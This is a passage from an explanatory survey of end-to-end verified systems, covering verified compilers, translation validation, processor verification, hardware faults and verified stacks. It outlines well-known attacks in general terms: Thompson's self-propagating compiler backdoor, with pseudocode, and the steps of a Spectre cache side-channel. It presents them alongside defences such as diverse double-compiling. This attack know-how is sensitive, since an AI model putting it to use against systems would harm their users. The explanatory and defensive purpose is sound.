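The compiler for the programming language CakeML is proved correct down to the bytes of the machine code it produces, so it doesn't need a separate assembler. The proof, written in the proof assistant HOL4, now extends to a verified processor. CakeML is a functional language with automatic memory management, so it is better suited to writing compilers and proof checkers than operating system kernels.

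Compilers for other languages can build on CakeML. In the previous section, Dafny proved the averaging function correct without help. The standard Dafny compiler then translates the program into another language, such as C#, and that language's compiler does the remaining translation. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) reports that people have found bugs in both Dafny's compiler and its verifier that could invalidate Dafny's guarantees.

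Nezamabadi and colleagues wrote a compiler from part of Dafny to CakeML and proved it correct. They also verified a replacement for the part of the verifier that works out which formulas have to be true. One difficulty is that their version of Dafny evaluates expressions from left to right, while CakeML evaluates them from right to left. Another is that CakeML has no command for leaving a function early, so the compiler uses CakeML's mechanism for signalling errors.

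They have compiled and run 18 examples, including a binary search. Their version of Dafny has loops, arrays and methods that call each other, but no objects yet. Its only numbers are integers of unlimited size, so a sum can't overflow. This version will need many more features before Dafny's users can switch to it.

### CompCert in nuclear power plants

The French company Framatome already uses CompCert for systems that shut down nuclear reactors safely, as *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes. Engineers draw a diagram in which blocks such as "add" or "multiply" pass signals to one another. A code generator turns the diagram into C, and CompCert turns the C into machine code for Arm processors. Framatome doesn't use any of CompCert's unproved extensions.

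A second program checks the code generator's output against the diagram every time, in place of a proof that the generator is correct. It checks that the C code contains exactly the diagram's blocks and connections, and that each block runs only after the blocks that supply its inputs. The two programs share no source code, so that a single mistake can't both cause an error in the C code and keep the checker from detecting it.

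CompCert's output was slow because the generated code copies thousands of small signals from one place to another, and CompCert couldn't optimise the copying. The copying also depended on the unproved last step in which Monniaux and Boulmé had found bugs. Berard and Kreckel changed a version of CompCert so that it merges neighbouring copies and moves more bytes at a time, and proved the new method correct. On 82 processors from a real plant specification, the code that distributes input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, or 1.90 times after they also reordered the signals. The change leaves less unproved code in the compiler, but Framatome hasn't yet included it in its product.

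### Checking each translation

Framatome's comparison of diagram and C code is an example of translation validation, in which engineers check each translation instead of proving that the translator is always right. Leroy defines a validator as a program that takes a source program S and a compiled program C and returns true or false. If the validator is proved to return true only when S and C match, an unverified compiler combined with it is as good as a verified one. When the check fails, the combined compiler can report an error or, if the failed step was an optimisation, keep the unoptimised code.

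Checking each translation with a validator is often easier than verifying the compiler, because checking an answer can be simpler than finding one. CompCert uses an unverified program to decide which values go in which registers, then checks the decision with verified code. Rice's theorem implies that no validator can be right about every pair of programs, so a sound validator sometimes rejects correct translations.

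seL4's developers use translation validation to connect their C code to the machine code that GCC produces. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein described the method in 2013:

1. One tool turns each C function into a graph of simple steps, using the same definition of C as the seL4 proof.
2. Another tool does the same for the machine code, using a formal model of the Arm processor. It also produces a proof that the graph matches the machine code.
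3. A third program looks for corresponding points in the two graphs and asks automatic solvers to prove that the graphs always agree there. For loops, it proves that if they agree in one round, they still agree in the next.

If seL4 contained the programmer's overflow check and GCC deleted it, step 3 might not find a mismatch, because C doesn't define what happens when signed numbers overflow. But the seL4 proof would already have failed, because it requires that signed numbers never overflow.

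In 2013 the method covered every C function in the seL4 proof at GCC's first optimisation level, and most of them at the second. It left out handwritten assembly code and some direct access to hardware. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser's reasons for not using CompCert instead. CompCert's proof uses a different logic from seL4's, and nobody can be certain that the two proofs assume the same meaning for C. One known difference, the treatment of signed overflow, is harmless because verified seL4 code never overflows.

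Validators can miss bugs too. One validator, smtgcc, looks for mistakes in GCC's optimisations. When Ni and Li reported one of the long-hidden bugs they had found, a GCC developer was shocked that smtgcc hadn't already found it. smtgcc's author replied that the tool needed support for `abort`, a function that stops a program immediately.

The table compares the options for someone who has a correct C program.

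| Option | Coverage | Speed of the machine code | Work | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC or LLVM with testing | Almost all C programs | Fastest | Little for the user | The whole compiler |
| CompCert | Most of C99 | Somewhat slower | Years for its developers, little for each program | Last printing step, assembler, linker |
| seL4's binary check | The verified C code of one kernel | That of GCC with moderate optimisation | A new check after every change | Parts of the checking tools, the solvers |

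Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* puts the work on CompCert up to 2009 at about three person-years. In tests at the time, the code it produced was on average 12% slower than GCC's at the second level of optimisation, but more than twice as fast as GCC's without optimisation. A 12% slowdown rarely matters for a small controller, but it might for a zkVM, because a proof takes more computation as the number of instructions grows. CompCert also doesn't compile Rust. Translation validation is more attractive when people need a particular compiler or its best optimisations, but they have to deal with every failed check, even when the compiler was right.

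### Sabotaged compilers

Ken Thompson's attack, from the first section, doesn't depend on a mistake. In outline, his altered compiler worked like this:

```python
def compile(source):
    if is_login_program(source):
        source = add_secret_password(source)
    if is_this_compiler(source):
        source = add_both_of_these_tests(source)
    return translate(source)
```

The attacker compiles the compiler once with both tests in it, then deletes them from the source code. The executable (the machine code file that people run) still contains the tests and adds them to any new copy of the compiler it builds, so recompiling from the clean source doesn't remove them.

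*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the idea of attacking programs through their compiler to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who described it in 1974 after examining the operating system Multics for the US Air Force. In 2009 antivirus companies found a virus, Induc, that did something similar. It altered installations of the Delphi compiler so that every program they compiled carried the virus to other Delphi users.

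A proof about a compiler's source code doesn't prevent the attack. Somebody has to compile CompCert before using it, and a sabotaged compiler could alter it while compiling it.

Wheeler's defence uses a second compiler. Suppose we are suspicious of A, the executable of a compiler that normally compiles itself. We have that compiler's source code and an unrelated compiler, T, that can compile it.

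1. Compile the source of A with T. The result, A1, contains different machine code from A, because T translates differently. But it should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Compile the source of A again, this time with A1. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source code, A and A2 were compiled from the same source by compilers that both behaved as that source specifies, so the two files should be identical. If A contains Thompson's tests, the comparison will show a difference, because T didn't add them to A2.

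Wheeler gives a formal proof of this and demonstrates it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with deliberate sabotage. The method needs several assumptions:

- The source code matches the version of A under test, and we know which compiler and settings produced A. If an older version produced it, we need the source of that version too.
- T compiles this source correctly and doesn't contain sabotage that affects the test. It may be slow or have bugs that don't matter here.
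- The compiler under test is deterministic, so it doesn't put the time of day or random numbers into its output.
- The computer and the comparison program used for the test are honest.

T doesn't have to be fully trusted, because an attacker could defeat the test only by sabotaging T so that it recognised the source of A and inserted the same malicious code. Repeating the test with several unrelated compilers, or with a very old one, makes this harder. A difference doesn't prove sabotage, though. When Wheeler tested tcc, a small C compiler, ordinary defects in tcc caused differences that he had to track down first.

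A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. People still have to read the source to find any back door written into it.

### Reproducible builds and small seeds

Most people don't compile their own software, so they also have to trust whoever compiled it. In 2020 investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system of the company SolarWinds. The attackers had added a back door to its network management software during compilation, so the back door did not appear in the stored source code.

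Reproducible builds make this kind of tampering easier to detect. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Several organisations can then build a program independently and compare the results. Developers often have to change their software first, because many builds include the current time, the name of a folder, or a list of files in whatever order the computer returned them. Debian, a large Linux distribution, has worked on this since 2013 and can now reproduce most of its packages.

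However, if everyone builds with the same sabotaged compiler, they all get the same sabotaged file. Reproducible builds therefore don't replace Wheeler's test, but they provide the determinism it needs.

Another approach is to start from an executable small enough for a person to check by hand. In 2023 the developers of Guix, another Linux distribution, built their compilers starting from a 357-byte program that turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. They use it to build a slightly better tool from readable source, then a simple assembler, then a compiler for a small part of C. Several steps later they have an old version of GCC, which can compile newer ones. The build still needs an operating system and some prebuilt software, and every step relies on the processor. The source code for all the steps is far too long for one person to read, although many people can share the work.

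These defences address tampering with compilers and builds, but not the attack that Tan and colleagues tried, which exploits a bug in an unaltered compiler whose executable matches its source. The compiler would pass Wheeler's test, and independent builders would all get the same wrong machine code. Tan and colleagues advise zkVM projects to track the known bugs in their compiler version, but this doesn't help against a bug that only the attacker knows about. A verified compiler or a sound check of the machine code could also stop that attack, but nobody has built either for all of Rust.

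## Guaranteeing the processor

A verified program compiled by a verified compiler still has to run on a chip. seL4's proof ends at formal descriptions of what Arm and RISC-V instructions do, and Heiser points out that nobody guarantees that real processors match these descriptions. A correct program can still fail because the processor's designers made a mistake, because the description leaves out something that matters, or because the individual chip is faulty.

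### Proving that a circuit follows the manual

Engineers design a processor in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The text looks like a program, but it describes registers that hold bits and the logic that computes their next contents at each clock tick. People can prove properties of this text much as they do for code.

Take the ADD instruction. A simple 32-bit adder has one small circuit for each position. The circuit at position i takes the digits aᵢ and bᵢ and a carry cᵢ, and produces a sum digit sᵢ and a carry for the next position. There are only eight possible inputs, so anybody can check that

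aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁

Now multiply the equation for position i by 2ⁱ and add up all 32 equations. Each carry between two positions appears once on both sides and cancels. The carry into position 0 is zero, which leaves

A + B = S + 2³² × c₃₂

So S is the low 32 bits of A + B, as the RISC-V manual requires. The proof covers all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs with eight cases and a little algebra.

A whole processor is harder to guarantee because it works on several instructions at once. The averaging function from the first section begins with `add a0, a0, a1` and `srli a1, a0, 31`. A typical processor starts the second instruction before the first has stored its sum in `a0`, so the circuit must pass the sum directly to the second instruction. If the designers forget this case, `srli` will use the old value of `a0`. The function will then return −2 instead of −1 as the average of 2 and −5, even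 though each instruction works correctly when tested alone.

To compare such a circuit with the ISA, we have to decide which ISA state a half-finished set of instructions represents. Jerry Burch and David Dill proposed an answer in 1994, which is to let the processor finish what it has started without fetching anything new. Write finish(s) for the registers and memory that result from circuit state s. For a processor that starts at most one instruction per tick, the proof has to show that

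finish(tick(s)) = execute(finish(s)) or finish(s)

Here `tick` advances the circuit by one clock tick and `execute` carries out one instruction as the ISA defines it. The second option covers ticks in which the processor starts no instruction because it is waiting. This is refinement, as in the seL4 proof. Somebody also has to prove that the processor never waits forever, since a chip that did nothing would satisfy the equation.

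The proof needs a formal model of the ISA to define `execute`. Manuals used to describe instructions mostly in prose, but Arm and RISC-V now have formal models. RISC-V's model runs as a simulator, so engineers can test it by booting an operating system on it.

Other tools turn the design into logic gates and then into a layout for the factory. Like compilers, these tools can introduce errors, so chip makers routinely use equivalence checkers, a form of translation validation, to compare the gates with the original design.

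### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor gave a wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. The engineer Ken Shirriff, in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), located the bug on the chip by examining the transistors under a microscope.

The Pentium did long division in base four. At each step it chose a digit q of the answer from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Negative digits allow a later step to correct a digit that was slightly too large. If p is what is left to divide and d is the divisor, the next step starts from 4(p − qd). All the later digits together can add or subtract at most

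2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + ... = 2/3

So q has to be within 2/3 of p/d. If p/d is 1.5, q can be 1 or 2. If p/d is 2.6, q has to be 2, and if the processor uses 0 instead, later digits can't correct the error.

The Pentium looked up q in a table with 2,048 entries, using the first few binary digits of p and d. Five entries that should have been 2 were 0. Intel blamed a script that had left out entries when copying the table to the chip. Shirriff found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and they lay exactly where they would if someone had set one boundary of the table slightly too low. This makes a mathematical mistake more likely than a copying error. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, blamed a faulty proof that shrinking the table was safe. Shirriff doubts this, partly because Colwell said the table came from an older processor, which had no such table.

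Because of the way the Pentium added, only about one in 9 billion random divisions used a missing entry. A billion random tests would have had about a 10% chance of finding the bug. The error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, and at worst in the fourth.

Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the bug once in 27,000 years. IBM, which made a competing processor, estimated once every 24 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*. The estimates differ because they assume different inputs. If people divide numbers that are a millionth below small whole numbers, such as 4.999999, about one division in 400 has a relative error of at least a millionth. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel, since only Nicely seems to have noticed the bug in actual use. Intel still had to offer everyone a replacement, which cost it $475 million.

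### What chip makers have proved since

AMD, Intel's main competitor, acted quickly. In 1995 J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that the division method of AMD's K5 processor always rounds correctly. David Russinoff later did the same for multiplication, division and square roots on AMD's Athlon.

Intel went further with its Core i7. Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had verified the whole execution cluster, which does the calculations for every instruction. The work took about 20 person-years, and Intel dropped its usual testing of the cluster.

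Alastair Reid and colleagues at Arm described a different method in 2016. They automatically translated Arm's manual into Verilog and used model checkers to look for instruction sequences that made a processor behave differently from the manual. They found bugs in all eight processors they tested. The model checkers checked sequences only up to a limited length, so the method is better at finding bugs than at proving that none remain.

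None of these companies has published a proof of a complete commercial processor. Academic teams have verified complete processors, some as part of end-to-end proofs, but these processors are much simpler than a laptop chip.

Chip makers publish lists of known mistakes, called errata. Intel's list for the Pentium had 21 in 1995, according to Shirriff. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich counted 2,563 in the lists for Intel Core and AMD processors since 2008. Many recur from one generation to the next, so the number of distinct mistakes is lower. Most occur only under an unusual combination of conditions. Manufacturers can correct some of them by updating the microcode, the internal instructions that control parts of the processor. Intel couldn't update the original Pentium's microcode, so it couldn't repair the division bug this way.

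Researchers keep finding serious design flaws:

- In 2024 a team at the German research centre CISPA ran the same random instructions on several RISC-V chips and compared the results, much as Csmith does with compilers. On the XuanTie C910, some instructions wrote straight to physical memory and ignored all protection, so any program could overwrite the operating system. Users had to turn off a whole group of instructions to prevent this.
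- In 2025 Google researchers found that AMD had protected microcode updates on several generations of processors with an example key from a public standard. Somebody with administrator rights could install their own microcode. In the demonstration, the instruction for random numbers always returned 4.
- Later in 2025 AMD confirmed that on its Zen 5 processors, some forms of an instruction for random numbers returned zero too often while reporting success.
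- In January 2026 CISPA researchers described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that lets the operator of a cloud computer interfere with a customer's protected virtual machine by shifting its stack pointer, which keeps track of function calls.

seL4's proof that programs can't change each other's data without permission would not hold on the XuanTie chip, even if every line of the proof were right. A proof that the chip implements its ISA would have exposed the faulty instructions.

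### Spectre

Some attacks work on processors that follow their ISA perfectly. The best known is Spectre, which Paul Kocher, Jann Horn and others made public in January 2018.

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor hundreds of clock ticks. If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor predicts the step from past outcomes and continues without waiting. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and restarts from the point where it made the prediction. The ISA describes only registers and memory, and a discarded prediction changes neither.

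It does leave a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. In general terms, the attack works like this:

1. A program that can read a secret contains a check such as `if (i < length)`, which stops it from reading past the end of a list.
2. The attacker gives the program many valid values of i, so the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
3. The attacker then gives a value of i that points past the list, to the secret. While the processor waits for `length`, it guesses that the check will succeed and reads the secret.
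4. Still guessing, the processor executes the program's next instruction, which reads a place in memory that depends on the value just read. This puts a copy of that place in the cache.
5. The processor discovers that i was too large and discards both results. The cache keeps the copy.
6. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each possible place. One is faster than the others, and this reveals the secret.

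The source code is correct, since it checks i before using it. The compiler translated it correctly, and the final contents of the registers and memory are what the ISA requires. All three layers could therefore be proved correct on a computer that leaks secrets. Programmers can add instructions that stop the processor from guessing after a sensitive check, but this slows the program down, and they have to find every place that needs it.

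Caches can leak information even without speculative execution. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes two programs, S and T, that take turns on one processor. T's memory accesses change what the cache contains. When S runs again, the speed of its own memory accesses can reveal which part of memory T used.

A version of seL4 can prevent this by dividing the outer cache between the programs. The processor core's own cache is too small to divide, so the kernel clears it at every switch. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because the time needed for clearing could otherwise reveal something. Developers tested this on Arm and Intel-type processors in 2019, and later moved it to a RISC-V processor with extra hardware for clearing.

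Sison and colleagues are working on a proof that the method works. Their model records every address the kernel accesses while it serves a program. They want to show that all of these addresses belong to that program, which would mean the kernel's accesses can't disturb another program's part of the cache. The proof must also assume that clearing removes every trace inside the core. Ordinary ISAs don't guarantee this, so a chip maker would have to add it to the contract.

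### How long a program can take

An airbag controller needs a guaranteed limit on its running time. A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run on a given processor. Measurements alone can't establish this time, for the same reason that tests can't establish correctness.

How long the five-instruction averaging function takes depends on what is in the cache. Suppose each instruction takes one tick once it is in the cache, and fetching a block into the cache takes 100 ticks. The five instructions take up 20 bytes, so they lie in one block or across two. The function takes 5 ticks if they are already in the cache and 205 if the processor has to fetch two blocks. Nothing in the source code, the machine code or the ISA shows which will happen.

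An analysis tool therefore needs a limit on how many times each loop can run, a model of what the cache may contain at each point, and the time each instruction takes. It then looks for the slowest path through the program. Adding up the worst case for each instruction can give a limit far above the true time. Following only the slowest outcome at each step can underestimate the time, because on some processors a fast memory access early in the run can make the whole run longer.

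A team did such an analysis for seL4 on Armv6 processors, which are now mostly obsolete. According to Heiser, seL4 is the only operating system kernel with memory protection known to have a sound analysis of this kind. But Arm stopped publishing how many ticks each instruction takes, so nobody could repeat the analysis for newer Arm chips. The kernel was still correct, but its timing guarantee went out of date. seL4's developers have recently redone the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V cores, whose public designs let anyone work out the timings.

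An engineer who needs a guaranteed limit on running time may therefore have to reject a faster processor because its maker keeps the details secret. A simple processor without a cache or speculative execution is also much easier to analyse, but slower on average.

### Cosmic rays and Rowhammer

A chip with a perfect design can still go wrong, because it stores each 0 or 1 as a small electric charge. Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits a chip can release enough charge to turn a 0 into a 1. In November 2025 Airbus asked airlines to modify about 6,000 A320-family aircraft after one suddenly pitched down in flight. Airbus said intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need.

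Engineers protect memory with error-correcting codes. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, so the hardware can correct any single wrong bit and detect any two. The code is unreliable if three or more bits in the same group change.

Programs can cause such errors themselves. Computer memory stores bits in rows of capacitors, which lose their charge unless the hardware refreshes them many times a second. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that reading the same row repeatedly can drain charge from neighbouring rows before the next refresh. They produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015 Google researchers used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to let an ordinary program take control of a computer.

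Most proofs about operating systems assume that memory changes only when something writes to it. seL4's integrity theorem covers malicious programs, but it also relies on this assumption. Rowhammer breaks the assumption because it lets a program change another program's memory by reading its own. Memory makers have added countermeasures, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them, including on recent DDR5 memory in 2025.

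### Processors that silently calculate wrongly

Until about 2021, most studies of faulty hardware focused on brief disturbances such as cosmic rays, and assumed roughly one fault per million devices. Then operators of large data centres began to report silent data corruption, in which a processor repeatedly gives wrong results without signalling an error. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) calls the cores responsible "mercurial" and reports that Google found a few of them per several thousand machines. Meta's *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) reports a rate of about one in a thousand devices.

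Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published more exact figures in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. They tested over a million processors at Alibaba for 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 were faulty. Tests before the processors entered service caught 3.26 of these, and regular tests in service caught the other 0.35. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 depending on the processor design, and newer designs didn't have lower rates.

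The faults can be hard to recognise. One Alibaba storage program kept reporting damaged data, and engineers took weeks to discover that a single instruction on one processor sometimes gave a wrong checksum. At Meta, a processor occasionally calculated the size of a file as zero, and a database lost files as a result. Some faults appear only at high temperatures or under heavy load. In calculations with fractions, faults usually corrupt the less significant bits, so the result looks plausible.

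These rates tell us how likely a large cluster is to contain a faulty processor. If each of n processors is faulty with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one faulty processor is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For 10,000 processors this gives:

| Rate | Faulty processors per 10,000 | Chance of at least one in a cluster of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's best design | 0.082 | 8% |
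| Found at Alibaba only in service | 0.348 | 29% |
| All found at Alibaba | 3.61 | 97% |
| Meta | 10 | 99.995% |

The 29% figure is the most relevant one for an operator who tests every processor first, but it is probably too low because it leaves out faults that no test has found. Wang and colleagues know of some faults that their tests missed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026) reports that researchers from Stanford and Google tried new checks on over 3,000 servers. The new checks found 39% more faulty servers than those already built into the same test programs.

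A faulty processor may also do little harm if its programs rarely use the broken part. The fraction of processors that are faulty is fairly well known, but *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has published how often programs in large data centres produce corrupted results.

### Faulty chips in AI training

The best recent measurements come from AI training, where thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work on one calculation for weeks. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure.

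Part of their method uses a property of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. To check that C = AB, add up each row of B to get a column of sums, multiply A by this column, and compare the result with the sums of the rows of C. For example:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 50

row sums of B:              11, 15
A times this column:        1*11 + 2*15 = 41,  3*11 + 4*15 = 93
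row sums of C:              19 + 22 = 41,      43 + 50 = 93
```

If a faulty GPU had calculated 23 instead of 22, the first row sum would be 42 and the check would fail. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes only about n². But AI training uses low-precision numbers, so rounding also makes the sums differ slightly. Lei and colleagues therefore calculate the sums at higher precision, repeat any suspicious calculation, and compare the two results bit by bit. Together with their other checks, this slowed training by 0.86%.

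One incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours means one about every 222 years for a single GPU, but one every eight days for a cluster of 10,000. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar figures from other companies. Google saw an incident every one to two weeks. Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs and attributed 1.4% of them to silent corruption, or about one such failure every eight days. These figures agree less closely than they appear to, because Meta counted failures and most of ByteDance's incidents never caused one.

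Zheng and colleagues studied 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, while 40% appeared after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Standard tests miss over 60% of faulty GPUs, because a fault may appear only with particular operations and numbers. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later.

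The two ByteDance teams reported different findings about memory. Zheng and colleagues say that memory was protected by error-correcting codes and caused none of their incidents. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single wrong bit in a GPU's memory, which the error-correcting code should have caught but didn't.

The effect on the trained model varies. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on healthy machines with models trained on faulty ones that Amazon had withdrawn from service. Most individual computation errors were small, but models trained on the faulty machines could still end up with different internal values, and on some machines the training error suddenly jumped. The problem affects more than one manufacturer's chips. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among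 the problems its engineers had to solve when they began large-scale training on AMD's GPUs.

### Three processors and a vote

Engineers who can't rely on one processor can use three and take the majority answer. Suppose each gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three fail, which has probability p³. The total is

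3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.001 this is about 0.000003, so voting makes a wrong result over 300 times rarer. The formula pessimistically assumes that two wrong answers always agree. It also assumes that the vote-counting circuit works, so designers keep that circuit simple or build several copies of it. If p is above one half, voting makes a wrong result more likely.

The calculation assumes that the processors fail independently. Three Pentiums with the faulty table would all have given Nicely the same wrong answer, so a vote would not have caught the error. Suppose that, besides its own faults, every processor shares a design flaw that affects one calculation in 10,000. The probability of a wrong result is then about 0.0001 + 0.000003. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, and adding more processors of the same type won't reduce it. Chips of one type may also wear out in the same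 way. In 2024 Intel traced crashes in two generations of desktop processors to high voltages that aged a particular circuit.

Using different processors and compilers guards against a flaw in any one of them. Each main flight control computer in the Boeing 777 contains three processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD, and Boeing used a different compiler for each. But all three run programs compiled from the same source code, so a mistake there would affect them all. Even programs written separately may not fail independently. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain.

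Voting and proof therefore work well together. A proof can rule out design mistakes that all three processors would share, and voting deals with random faults that no proof about the design can prevent.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a completely reliable proof of a running program's behaviour is impossible, even in theory. We can prove that an algorithm has a property, because an algorithm is an abstract object and we decide what its steps mean. But a program running on a computer is a physical process, so any conclusion about its behaviour needs a premise such as "this chip adds correctly". Only observation can support that premise, and observation can't make it certain.

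The article angered many computer scientists. Ten of them wrote a letter calling it ill-informed and irresponsible, and arguing that verification researchers had never claimed to prove anything about physical hardware. Some sellers were less careful. In the late 1980s the British government promoted Viper, a processor for safety-critical uses, as formally verified. Avra Cohn, who had worked on the proofs, warned that they concerned a model of the design and covered only part of the path from the specification to the circuit. In 1991 a company that had bought rights to Viper sued the Ministry of Defence, claiming that the ministry had exaggerated what had been proved. The company went out of business before a court ruled.

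Fetzer was right about certainty, as the faulty chips at Alibaba and ByteDance illustrate. But proofs can still be useful for real machines. A proof shows that if the chip follows its ISA, the program meets its specification. Engineers can measure how often chips depart from the ISA and use that rate to estimate how often the guarantee will fail.

Measurement can't easily replace the proof. To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a common target for critical aircraft systems, engineers would need to run it for about 114,000 years, or run thousands of copies for decades. Even then, the result would apply only to inputs like those in the test. An attacker who knows about a design flaw can trigger it every time, however rare it is on random inputs. A proof that covers every input removes this problem for the design, but it can't show how often a circuit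 will fail after a year of heavy use, which engineers have to measure on the chips themselves.

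## Joining the three guarantees in one proof

A system can fail even when its program, compiler and processor have separate proofs, because each proof makes assumptions about the neighbouring layers and these assumptions may not match.

Some small RISC-V processors have no circuit for multiplication. When such a processor reaches a `mul` instruction, it interrupts the program and jumps to a handler, which computes the product by adding and shifting. Suppose somebody writes the handler in C, proves that it returns the right product, and compiles it with a verified compiler. By convention, a compiled RISC-V function may overwrite about half of the registers, because any code that calls a function first saves the values it still needs. But the interrupted program saved nothing, because it was executing a single instruction that should change only one register according to the ISA. If the program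 was keeping its position in a list in another register, the handler may have overwritten it.

The program, handler, compiler and processor are all correct by their own specifications, but the system lacks a few lines of assembly code that save all the registers and restore them afterwards. *Verifying Software Emulation of an Unsupported Hardware Instruction* (Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala, 2024) proves that, with a handler that emulates a missing instruction, user programs behave as if the processor had every instruction in hardware. The theorem doesn't mention saved registers, but it could not be proved for a handler that failed to restore one.

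### Bugs at the edges of proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages that keeps the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to program because messages can get lost or arrive twice and servers can crash at any moment.

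The search found 16 bugs:

| Place | Bugs | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes or hangs |
| Specification | 2 | A faulty program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools report success without a proof |

Five of the shim bugs involved communication. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands, so a client could put a line break inside data and make the server execute the rest as a second command. Later requests then received the wrong answers. Three bugs involved the disk. After every 1,000 events, a Verdi server saved a snapshot of its data, but it deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash at that moment lost data that the verified protocol relied on.

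The last three shim bugs involved resource limits, and one of these was in code generated from the verified part. A function that lists missing log entries calls itself once for each entry. It would always return the right list if memory were unlimited, but each unfinished call uses memory, and the server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim bug because the proof didn't cover memory use.

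One of the specification bugs is disputed. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so the server has to recognise repeats. Otherwise, a request to add 1 might add 2. IronFleet's servers did this, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency didn't include handling repeats.

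The worst tool bug was also in IronFleet. Its build program read the verifier's error count but ignored a separate message that the prover had crashed. If the prover crashed, the build program would accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's package included libraries for the wrong type of machine.

None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol. Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of serious bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, with at least one in each system. The totals aren't comparable, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. But both groups implement protocols, so the difference there is good evidence that the proofs worked. A coding error can survive verification only if the specification or the verifier has a matching error.

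### The Computational Logic stack

An obvious way to deal with bugs at the edge of a proof is to extend the proof to cover more of the system. A verified stack is a system whose proofs connect all the layers, from the application to the hardware design. *Special Issue on System Verification* (Bevier, Hunt and colleagues, 1989) describes the first one, built by the company Computational Logic in Austin, Texas. The stack had a 32-bit processor called the FM8502, an assembly language called Piton, a compiler for a small language related to Pascal, and a simple operating system kernel.

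Piton had 65 instructions, and the programs that translated it to machine code took about 1,400 lines. In *A Mechanically Verified Language Implementation*, Moore (1988) proves that if a Piton program can run to completion without error, then running its translation on the FM8502 leaves the right final values in memory. As with CompCert, the theorem doesn't cover programs that go wrong, for example by adding two natural numbers whose sum doesn't fit in one word.

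Nobody could manufacture the FM8502, partly because its design connected some gates to an unrealistic number of others. Warren Hunt and Bishop Brock therefore designed and verified the FM9001, which a chip maker produced. Moore changed the part of Piton that generates machine code and proved it correct again, so the rest of the stack could move to the new chip.

In 1992 Matthew Wilding wrote a Piton program that wins the game of Nim whenever a winning strategy exists. Wilding also proved limits on how many instructions and how much stack memory it uses. According to Wilding, nobody had conventionally tested the chip, the Piton compiler or the program, and each worked the first time. The result is impressive, but it covers only one small program. Moore later called the stack's high-level languages "too simple to be of practical use", partly because they had no input or output.

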